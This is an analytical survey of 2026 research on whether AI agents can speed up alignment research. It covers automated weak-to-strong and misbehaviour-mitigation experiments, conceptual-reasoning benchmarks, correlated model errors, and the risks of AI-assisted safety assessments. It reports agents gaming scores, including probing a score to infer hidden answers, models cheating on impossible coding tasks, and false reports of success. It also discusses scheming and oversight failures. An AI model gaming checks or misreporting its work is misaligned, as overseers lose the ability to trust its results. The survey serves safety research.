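*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a more demanding test with human judges. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors clearly rejected both results. This is a small sample, and authors may be hard on approaches that differ from their own. Still, the agents failed at AI research itself, so capabilities researchers also have problems that AI tools can't yet do much to solve.

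METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, came to a similar conclusion in its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, which found agents strong where progress is easy to verify and weaker than experts in judgement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026), compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low branches. In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Cunningham adds that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so extra spending soon stops helping. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort looks like an exception, since it used 130 billion tokens to produce something that people had not yet produced. It was also in mathematics, where it is worth paying for many attempts because somebody can recognise the successful one.

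An AI classified 540 of the models' final submissions in TasteVal and found none with a structurally new component. There were also none among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' final submissions contained none either, so TasteVal doesn't show that original ideas are all AI lacks. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard one and 8% modified one. Perhaps nobody is likely to invent something in 40 hours on one chip.

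### Nine agents on an alignment problem

Two experiments at Anthropic show what happens when alignment researchers find a problem on which progress can be measured with a good score. The first, from April 2026, concerned how people might supervise an AI more capable than they are. Researchers often study this by having a weak model teach a strong one. The weak teacher labels the training examples and gets some wrong, and the aim is to train the strong student to do better than its teacher instead of copying the mistakes.

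Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose this problem because they could grade it by its outcome, which they say is untrue of most alignment research today. The score is

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose a weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75% of the time, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

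The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had its own computing environment and could propose ideas, run experiments and read the others' findings on a shared forum. Their best method recovered 97%, and their work cost about $18,000 in total.

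The difference is large, but the agents had several advantages. They worked a total of 800 hours, more than two people could work in a week, and they could look for new methods while the people were tuning old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the 97% partly reflects how well their methods suited those particular test questions.

A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks and models. The best one also did well at judging mathematical answers and computer code, while another worked for mathematics but failed for code. Wen and colleagues then adapted a third to Claude Sonnet 4.0, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out what the larger model knew, and think a different approach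 might have worked. They also say the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

So the agents became very good at raising the score without solving the problem it stood for. The small models gave quick feedback because each training run took less than two hours. But they tested the researchers' question only indirectly, and the failure with Sonnet 4.0 shows that good results on small models can leave much of that question unanswered.

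The agents also had some help. They found better methods, and faster, when each was given a different research direction to start from. Without that, most of them soon settled on the same few ideas.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on problems closer to those a company faces just before releasing a model (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deceiving users, flattering them and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model.

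In every attempt, an agent read earlier work, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The program took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

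For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, the trained models behaved better than the untrained model in conversations where another AI made up new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. In both Anthropic experiments, some agents tried to game the scores.

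For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

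The authors warn against reading this as a direct comparison between people and agents. The people could not see how their idea performed and improve it, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of that many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Both advantages came from having a reliable score that was easy to get. This makes the experiment a poor comparison of human and AI ideas, but quite good evidence for the first premise, which is about what AI tools can do when they have feedback.

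Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents a different human idea each did not help either, although different starting points had helped in the April experiment. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell why their results differed, but a lack of experienced researchers' ideas does not seem to have limited the August agents.

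The improvements may have harmed the small models in a way that the agents' score did not measure. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them their scores on this skill fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check on general ability missed this because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but drops in all ten cases suggest a real effect. This matters for alignment in particular because following instructions is a large part of doing what users intend.

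Another experiment went better than April's attempt with a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The early version had been through only the first part of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the early version's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so a different test might show a larger gap between the two versions.

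### Fast and slow work within alignment

Research speed therefore differs within alignment as well as between alignment and capabilities. Agents can try hundreds of ways to make a model less flattering because researchers can already measure flattery. They have no comparable measure of success at finding out what a model knows but does not say, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of a hard-to-supervise problem.

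Chen and colleagues also expect the fast part to slow down. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after an agent has been working for days, so researchers need many long runs to see them. A method that takes 30 minutes to train might then take weeks to test. They worry that alignment would keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

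Researchers can make some problems checkable by finding a way to measure them. Wen and colleagues think finding these measures is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, now that agents can propose and test ideas so easily. But making a good measure takes human judgement, and for something like honesty it is partly conceptual work. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model answers themselves before they accepted each benchmark.

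## How well AI reasons where results cannot be checked

Nobody can mark an AI's essay on free will against the correct answer, so it is harder to say how good AI is at philosophy than at mathematics. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and Anthropic have built three benchmarks for this kind of reasoning. In August 2026 they combined the three into a single score, presented in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The researchers want AI to become useful for reducing AI risks before it can do very dangerous things, and much of the work of reducing those risks gives no practical feedback. For example, Cooper points out that people who reason about AIs more capable than any human have no obvious set of similar cases to learn from.

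### Marking arguments instead of conclusions

The largest part of the index is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). It assumes that people can often agree on how good an argument is even if they disagree about its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) gives the example of utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. One objection is that the theory runs into trouble when the amount of good is infinite. Supporters and opponents can both see that this is a sensible objection to the general theory but hardly matters to somebody who defends the theory only for finite cases.

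LMCA contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Six scales cover specific features, including how central the attacked point is to the position, how successful the attack is, and how much of what the argument claims is correct. The seventh is an overall rating. A model rates the same arguments and scores well if its ratings are close to the experts'.

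One of the position texts argues that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises, which many philosophers deny. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first objection in the dataset is that the first premise contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. Three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better objection is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that isn't a purely factual claim. The same experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and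 1.

Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gave the bad objection 0.9. It wrote several paragraphs of explanation, but they mostly restated the objection and called it well known. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much. They were able to prevent some of these failures, but not all, by first showing the model a few examples.

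### How far the experts agree

LMCA depends on good ratings, so Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate 52 of the arguments, then discuss their disagreements for seven or eight hours. They measured the average distance between sets of ratings, giving some scales more weight than others. Before the discussion, each expert's ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 from the group's final average, and afterwards they were 0.058 to 0.069 from it. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, were 0.169 away.

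The experts agreed with one another more than the model agreed with them, even before any discussion. They also largely agreed on how strong one argument was despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, as the method requires. Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over how convincing the raters found a thought experiment that appealed to intuition, and more discussion might not have settled it.

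Most of the dataset has been checked much less. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the arguments have only one. A model could therefore score well partly by sharing Cooper's philosophical tastes. Cooper also rechecked some ratings where the best AI judges disagreed most, which may have moved a few of them towards the models' answers. The other raters come from the same small research community, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have disagreed more.

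A model could also do well on the test without understanding the arguments, because it could often guess an objection's rating from the writing style. Long objections that the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak. But the researchers deliberately added model-written objections on which their best AI judges disagreed. These make the test harder, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

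### Testing beliefs against each other

ACCoRD, the Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. This requires no expert opinion about the questions themselves.

Let *A* be the claim that insects can feel pain and *B* the claim that farming them is wrong. The researchers might ask one copy of a model how likely *A* is, and a separate copy how likely it is that *A* and *B* are both true. Suppose the copies answer 30% and 40%. The probability of *A* has two parts:

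P(*A*) = P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* and not *B*).

With these answers, the last term would have to be −10%, which is impossible. The model has made a mistake, and the researchers can know this without knowing anything about insects. To satisfy the constraint, P(*A*) must be at least as large as P(*A* and *B*).

Answers of 30% and 20% would pass, but so would 90% and 80%, and the constraint doesn't show which pair reflects the better view of insects. A model that answered 50% to both questions would pass too. Failing is therefore good evidence of bad reasoning, but passing shows less about whether a model reasons well. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

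### Decision theory with an answer key

The third part, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that are evidence of what someone else will do or has done. An AI may face more of these decisions than people do, because it can meet copies of itself, and because its developers can run it in advance to predict its choices.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers a person two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. Evidential decision theory judges each choice by the outcome it gives reason to expect, so it recommends taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, that choice yields an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both yields an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000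 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

Questions about what either theory recommends have right answers, but philosophers still disagree about which theory people should follow. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, all of DTBench's scored questions have correct answers. Another 130 unscored questions are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. For the purposes of Premise 1, DTBench is therefore closer to a mathematics test than to a test of conceptual reasoning. But it does show whether a model understands the theories well enough to argue about them.

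### The scores so far

| Part | Weight | What the model does | What decides its score | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | rates arguments against a position | agreement with experts | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | states probabilities and preferences | logical consistency | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | answers multiple-choice questions | an answer key | about 100 |

The index runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100. For LMCA, Epoch AI reports the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, so a model loses nothing by rating every argument a little too high. Measured by squared error, only a few leading models in 2025 came closer to the experts' overall ratings than a constant guess of the average rating, about 0.3.

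Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85 on LMCA. That gives a ceiling for the whole index of

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026 the highest LMCA score was 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1 points), by Claude Opus 5. Cooper and colleagues report that scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. If this continues, they expect that from about August 2027 the benchmark will be too easy to tell the best models apart, though they call this a loose estimate.

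Scores differ across the parts that make up the total. Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD are well below their ceilings. Models do best on the part with an answer key, as Premise 1 predicts. But the reason may just be that DTBench is easier. Epoch AI notes that random guessing gets 40% of DTBench questions right, and a student can learn how to apply a decision theory from a textbook.

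A computer can mark the answers to ACCoRD and DTBench, so up to 40 of the index's 100 points don't depend on a person's judgement of an argument. LMCA is a more useful measure of how good AI is at conceptual reasoning.

### Judging and inventing

LMCA gives the model a finished position and a finished objection to it. An alignment researcher usually starts with neither, and plenty of people can recognise a good objection that they would never have thought of. For example, to define what it means for an AI to accept correction, somebody has to think of a definition, notice that a persuasive agent could satisfy it without being safe, and come up with a better one.

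Cooper and colleagues also have a way to test how well models write arguments. They ask one model for a new objection to a position, then have a second model rate it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing objections to the same position. They consider these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add a test like this to the index. It would measure something closer to research, but the model would still be responding to a position someone else had chosen and written down. The test would not measure whether a model that can object to a bad definition can also produce a good one.

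A reliable AI judge would be very useful even if it never produced original ideas, because a researcher could use it to pick the best of many attempts. But a judge that rates bad arguments highly is no better than a careless human reviewer. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an open model that had not yet been trained on expert ratings gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written objections that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

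LMCA can't measure a judge that is better than its experts, either. If a model noticed a flaw that all of them had missed, its rating would differ from theirs and it would lose points. This matters little while models are clearly worse than the experts, but it will matter more as they approach the experts' level. Today's experts may well rate the most valuable conceptual work in alignment badly at first.

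### Whether philosophical ability comes with general ability

AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. If those models also became much better at philosophy, AI would depend less on feedback than Premise 1 suggests.

Cooper and colleagues studied this in 2025 by comparing how models ranked objections to the same position. If a model puts two objections in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the expert's ratings of them. If it ranks them as tied, its error is half that difference. Reversing objections rated 0.9 and 0.2 therefore gives an error of 0.7, while reversing objections rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The researchers averaged these errors over 856 pairs of objections to 255 positions, giving each position equal weight.

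| Model | Version from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | – | 0.173 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about ±0.02, but the trend is clear. GPT-5's error was less than half that of random ratings, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly better than chance. Within each company, newer and larger models usually did better, and the overall order resembled the rankings on general benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how close the match is.

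This is a problem for a strong version of Premise 1, in which AI improves only where it gets feedback, but less of a problem for the version the argument needs. A ranking shows which model is better, but not how useful either one is. Suppose each new model saved mathematicians half their time and philosophers a twentieth of theirs. The models would rank in the same order in both subjects, but AI would still be speeding up mathematics far more than philosophy.

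A second comparison in the same paper supports Premise 1 more directly. Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Companies train this mode mainly on problems with checkable answers. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The changes were generally small compared with the uncertainty. Their best guess is that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

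The comparison has limits. The models without thinking mode still wrote out some reasoning before giving their ratings, so the extra reasoning may have had little to add. GPT-5 and o3-pro, the two best models in the full ranking, were both trained to reason at length, but neither was in the ten pairs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Repeating the comparison with models from late 2026 would be one of the more useful tests of Premise 1, because this kind of comparison isolates the effect of training on checkable problems better than a ranking does.

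The 2026 results suggest that among the strongest models, scores on the index are only loosely related to general ability. For three companies, including Anthropic and Google, the company's best model on many other benchmarks is not its best on the index. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored below Opus 5, even though the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to answer.

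williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, goes much further and calls AI's weakness at conceptual reasoning "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities". If that were true of the skill LMCA measures, the ranking of models would not look so much like the general ones. It could be true of some broader skill, such as the ability to work out a new view and act on it consistently. williawa also regards the weakness as a large part of what keeps current AI systems safe, and so doesn't want researchers to fix it.

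Together, the benchmarks suggest that AI gets better at judging arguments as it gets better in general, but that extra training on checkable problems improves this skill less than it improves mathematics. They don't measure how much faster a conceptual researcher works with AI. The only evidence here about that speedup is what researchers say about their own work.

### Writing can be sped up before thinking

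In 2024, one alignment researcher wrote online that language models were pretty worthless for the thinking part of conceptual work. That was reasonable at the time, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from that year, ranked objections only slightly better than random ratings did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did a good deal better in October.

The same researcher estimated that communication took between 60% and 90% of the effort in the conceptual work they cared about most, such as planning what to do if a company catches its AI misbehaving. That meant finding the right way to frame an idea and writing it up so that other people could understand it. Language models could in theory help a lot with this.

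If communication takes a share *w* of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, while thinking takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *w* + *w*/*s*).

Suppose AI makes communication three times as fast. If communication takes 60% of researchers' time, their work as a whole goes about 1.7 times as fast, and if it takes 90%, 2.5 times. If communication took no time, the speedup would be 2.5 times in the first case and 10 times in the second. So an AI that contributes nothing to the thinking could still speed up conceptual research a good deal, depending on how much of their time researchers spend communicating.

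The speedup from AI help with writing may be smaller than this. People often discover that an idea doesn't work when they try to write it down, and a researcher who hands the writing to AI may miss the problem. Communication is also probably a smaller share of the work for someone who spends months looking for the right definition and has nothing to write up yet. And faster writing gives everybody else more to read, which could slow down a field that has to judge its work by argument.

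### A speedup that shrank when feedback slowed

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives a more detailed account, by a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a neural network into simpler parts so that people can understand what each one does. This work is both conceptual and experimental, and the researcher considers it more conceptual than most of what people call safety research. The researcher used to believe that safety research could go ten times as fast only with AIs so capable that they might take over, though speedups of two or three times seemed plausible without them.

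The researcher changed this view after looking at how the team spent its time. The team would train toy models with many different settings, study the results for what might be going wrong, and then try more settings or change the method. AI agents could do several rounds of this and give the researchers a selection of results to review. With another 6 to 12 months of better tools, and no better models, the researcher expected the work to go three to five times as fast as it had a year earlier. Over the previous month or two, it might already have been going 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

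Most of the expected gain came from trying different settings, where the team had concrete measurements and seldom needed to think hard. The researcher expected that designing good changes to the method would be too difficult for current models. But if an agent gave a strong researcher several suggestions, one might happen to be right or help them notice the underlying problem.

Two months later, the researcher cut the estimated speedup for the current work to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, the measurements were harder to interpret, and the team had to think more carefully about which methods were worth trying. The researcher still thought better tools could have made the earlier work three to five times as fast.

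This is unusually good evidence for Premise 1 for one person's guess, because the researcher, the subject and the tools were much the same in both estimates, and the expected speedup fell by half or more when feedback became slower and less clear. However, both estimates are forecasts of what better tools would do rather than measurements. Slower experiments would also reduce the speedup in capabilities research, where training a large model can take months.

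Another researcher replied that people in the field do waste a ridiculous amount of time on routine tasks, but doubted that the tasks were easy to automate. This researcher had already set up experiments to give quick feedback, and expected better software to help more than handing work to agents. If many researchers have set up their experiments this way, AI tools will save them less time than the first account suggests.

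### Criticism, proofs and ideas

AI now seems to help with criticism as well. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports a sudden improvement in 2026. Earlier models had not been worth asking for some kinds of help, but almost everything Fable 5 noticed in one draft was correct. This is a first impression from an AI commentator who does not work on alignment theory, but it fits the rise in LMCA scores. Criticism is also a natural place for AI to become useful early, because a writer can usually confirm a mistake once someone points it out.

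AI should speed up proofs more easily than criticism. The 2024 commenter expected language models to be somewhat worse at mathematical theory than at machine learning research, but saw no clear reason for a large gap in future. After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, that forecast now seems, if anything, too cautious. Once alignment theorists have settled on a definition, they can probably have an AI do much of the work of proving what follows from it, and have a computer check the proof.

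That leaves the ideas, including the definition itself. The parameter decomposition researcher, who gave the most optimistic estimate, still thought a shortage of good ideas was the main thing holding back research on extinction risk from AI. On this view, AI helps mainly by taking over other work so that people have more time to think. If a researcher spends half the week on routine work and agents take over all of it, the time for thinking doubles. After that, better agents of the same kind can't free any more time, and further progress depends on how good the thinking is.

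## Whether AI can be made reliable on questions nobody can check

AI's dependence on feedback may not last. If developers could make AI reliable on questions without checkable answers, AI tools would speed up conceptual alignment research too, and the first premise would no longer count against them. Researchers are working on several ways to do this. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the problem is hard to avoid, even if AI agents never try to sabotage the research.

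### How a safety assessment can go wrong

In one plan, a company's current AI agents help human researchers estimate how likely the next generation of agents is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them. The hope is that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older agents can do the research the newer ones require.

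Bowkis and colleagues think the estimate depends on judgements that are hard to supervise. Because the direct test of alignment is too dangerous, researchers have to test an AI's honesty, examine its internal workings or experiment on weaker models, then judge how much they can infer about the AI they care about. They also have to combine many results that may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

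Imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scheming seemed as likely as not before the papers, and that each paper's results are twice as likely if the agents are not scheming. If the papers were independent, the odds against scheming would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing. The probability of scheming becomes

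0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

This is about fifty times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any of the experiments.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers can go wrong in the same way, since people also share biases and assumptions. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find, mainly because of how developers train it. Suppose a model makes 80 mistakes that reviewers would notice and 20 that they wouldn't. Training on the reviewers' approval might remove nearly all of the 80 and leave the 20. The model's work would be much better, but reviewers would catch almost none of the remaining mistakes.

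AI's mistakes may also be unfamiliar. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file that tests for scheming, and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Similarly, in Anthropic's April experiment, an agent could work out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether its score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks their agents used, although they found them afterwards.

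Agents could also produce more research than people have time to review, or use arguments that people can't follow. If agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later work that relies on it.

In most sciences, researchers eventually find such errors by continuing to experiment. The physicists Michelson and Morley cast doubt on the aether in 1887, and special relativity made it unnecessary in 1905. But a company that overestimates an AI's safety might deploy it before anyone notices the mistake, and then be unable to undo the damage. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must make these judgements reliably the first time.

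The argument is about how AI research could mislead people, not how often it would. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research after human review, and they have not measured the error rate of either. They do cite companies' own tests of recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These results show that models will produce work that only looks finished, but not that reviewers would miss it, since the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

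### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Checking one model's answers against those of several others works badly if they all make the same error, and on questions with known answers they often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

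Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] ÷ *n*.

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only about 15%. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is 53%. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring the total reduction above 23%.

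The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since everyone will fail to predict a surprising event. But the correlation may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A company that automates its research will probably use many copies of its own best model, which would be even less independent.

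This is good evidence for one part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, but all of it comes from questions with known answers. Nobody can measure shared errors the same way on questions without known answers. One advantage of similar mistakes is that once a person finds one, developers can try to correct it in every copy.

### Training on questions that have answers

One way around the problem is to train AI on tasks people can check and hope that it also becomes reliable on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might learn to design a good new one. The two tasks seem to require a similar understanding of models. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn only to predict the results of bad tests.

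Some training carries over to other subjects. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites studies in which reinforcement learning on mathematics improved models in many areas outside mathematics. It also notes that DeepSeek-R1 was very good at creative writing, even though most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning problems. R1 is weak evidence, however, because DeepSeek also trained it with a reward model for general helpfulness, which could have improved its writing.

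Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated these effects. They trained copies of a small language model with the same method, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised on mathematics problems, and a program marked its answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, and a reward model scored its replies.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
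|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, marked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training improved conversation scores a lot, but only 45% as much as conversation training did on one test and 71% as much on the other. Training on more questions with known answers did not seem to help further. Another model had trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, and scored about the same on conversation as the copy trained on mathematics.

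I would not conclude much about philosophy from these results. The models were small, and the conversation tests used an AI judge to choose the better of two replies. People can usually tell whether they like a reply, so conversation is easier to supervise than conceptual alignment research. The reward model was also meant to predict what people would like, which gave the second copy an advantage on those tests. The experiment does show that a large improvement in one kind of task can carry over only partly to another, even when both copies become equally good at mathematics.

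*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) comes closer to the real problem. It tests ways to find out whether a model considers a statement true when nobody can provide the right answer. One method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it reads easy statements labelled true or false, then applies the classifier to harder ones. Other methods use no labels and look for answers that are consistent with each other.

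The researchers tested the methods on data with realistic complications, and none was reliable. When the statements were political claims, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead of truth, although the researchers had clearly prompted for truth. In another test, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. They wanted the methods to be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but many were at least as confident about the politics. One method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

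Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and did not test every available method. Their mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial. The failure is still worrying because conceptual questions often involve values and have no agreed answer. A researcher who used such a method on one would get a confident reply and have no way to tell that the method had found the wrong thing.

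*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a more ambitious proposal from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. Developers would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those AIs the philosophical questions.

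The plan assumes that whatever works on checkable questions also works on the rest. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this may not hold, especially in ethics, where good reasoning from bad starting intuitions might still lead to the wrong view. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions that very different approaches agree on. But if the AIs had all learned from much the same human writing, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that answer important moral questions correctly.

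Even an AI that is good at philosophy might not do it the way people want. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable enough by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to use the ability. For example, a very capable AI might know that people will approve or reject a plan depending on how it describes the plan, so it can't settle whether it is manipulating them by asking them. Carlsmith also thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept like manipulation to such cases. If so, an AI could become excellent at mathematics and science without learning to extend the concept in the way people would endorse.

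### Breaking a judgement into parts

Another approach is to improve the feedback. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people supervise work they couldn't evaluate alone. In debate, for example, one AI defends a claim and another attacks it. The attacking AI has an incentive to point out the weakest step in the argument, and a reviewer who couldn't assess all 200 pages of an argument might be able to assess that one step.

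This works best when the steps are easier to judge than the whole. In a safety assessment, one step might be to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the company's next agents. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the overall risk. Somebody also has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that may depend on the same assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers, and existing methods have no good way to combine them.

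Carlsmith similarly doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Carlsmith is more hopeful about evaluating research that AIs produce at the level of the best human experts, because experts already evaluate each other's work. But experts can usually assume that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, and they may not be able to assume this about an AI.

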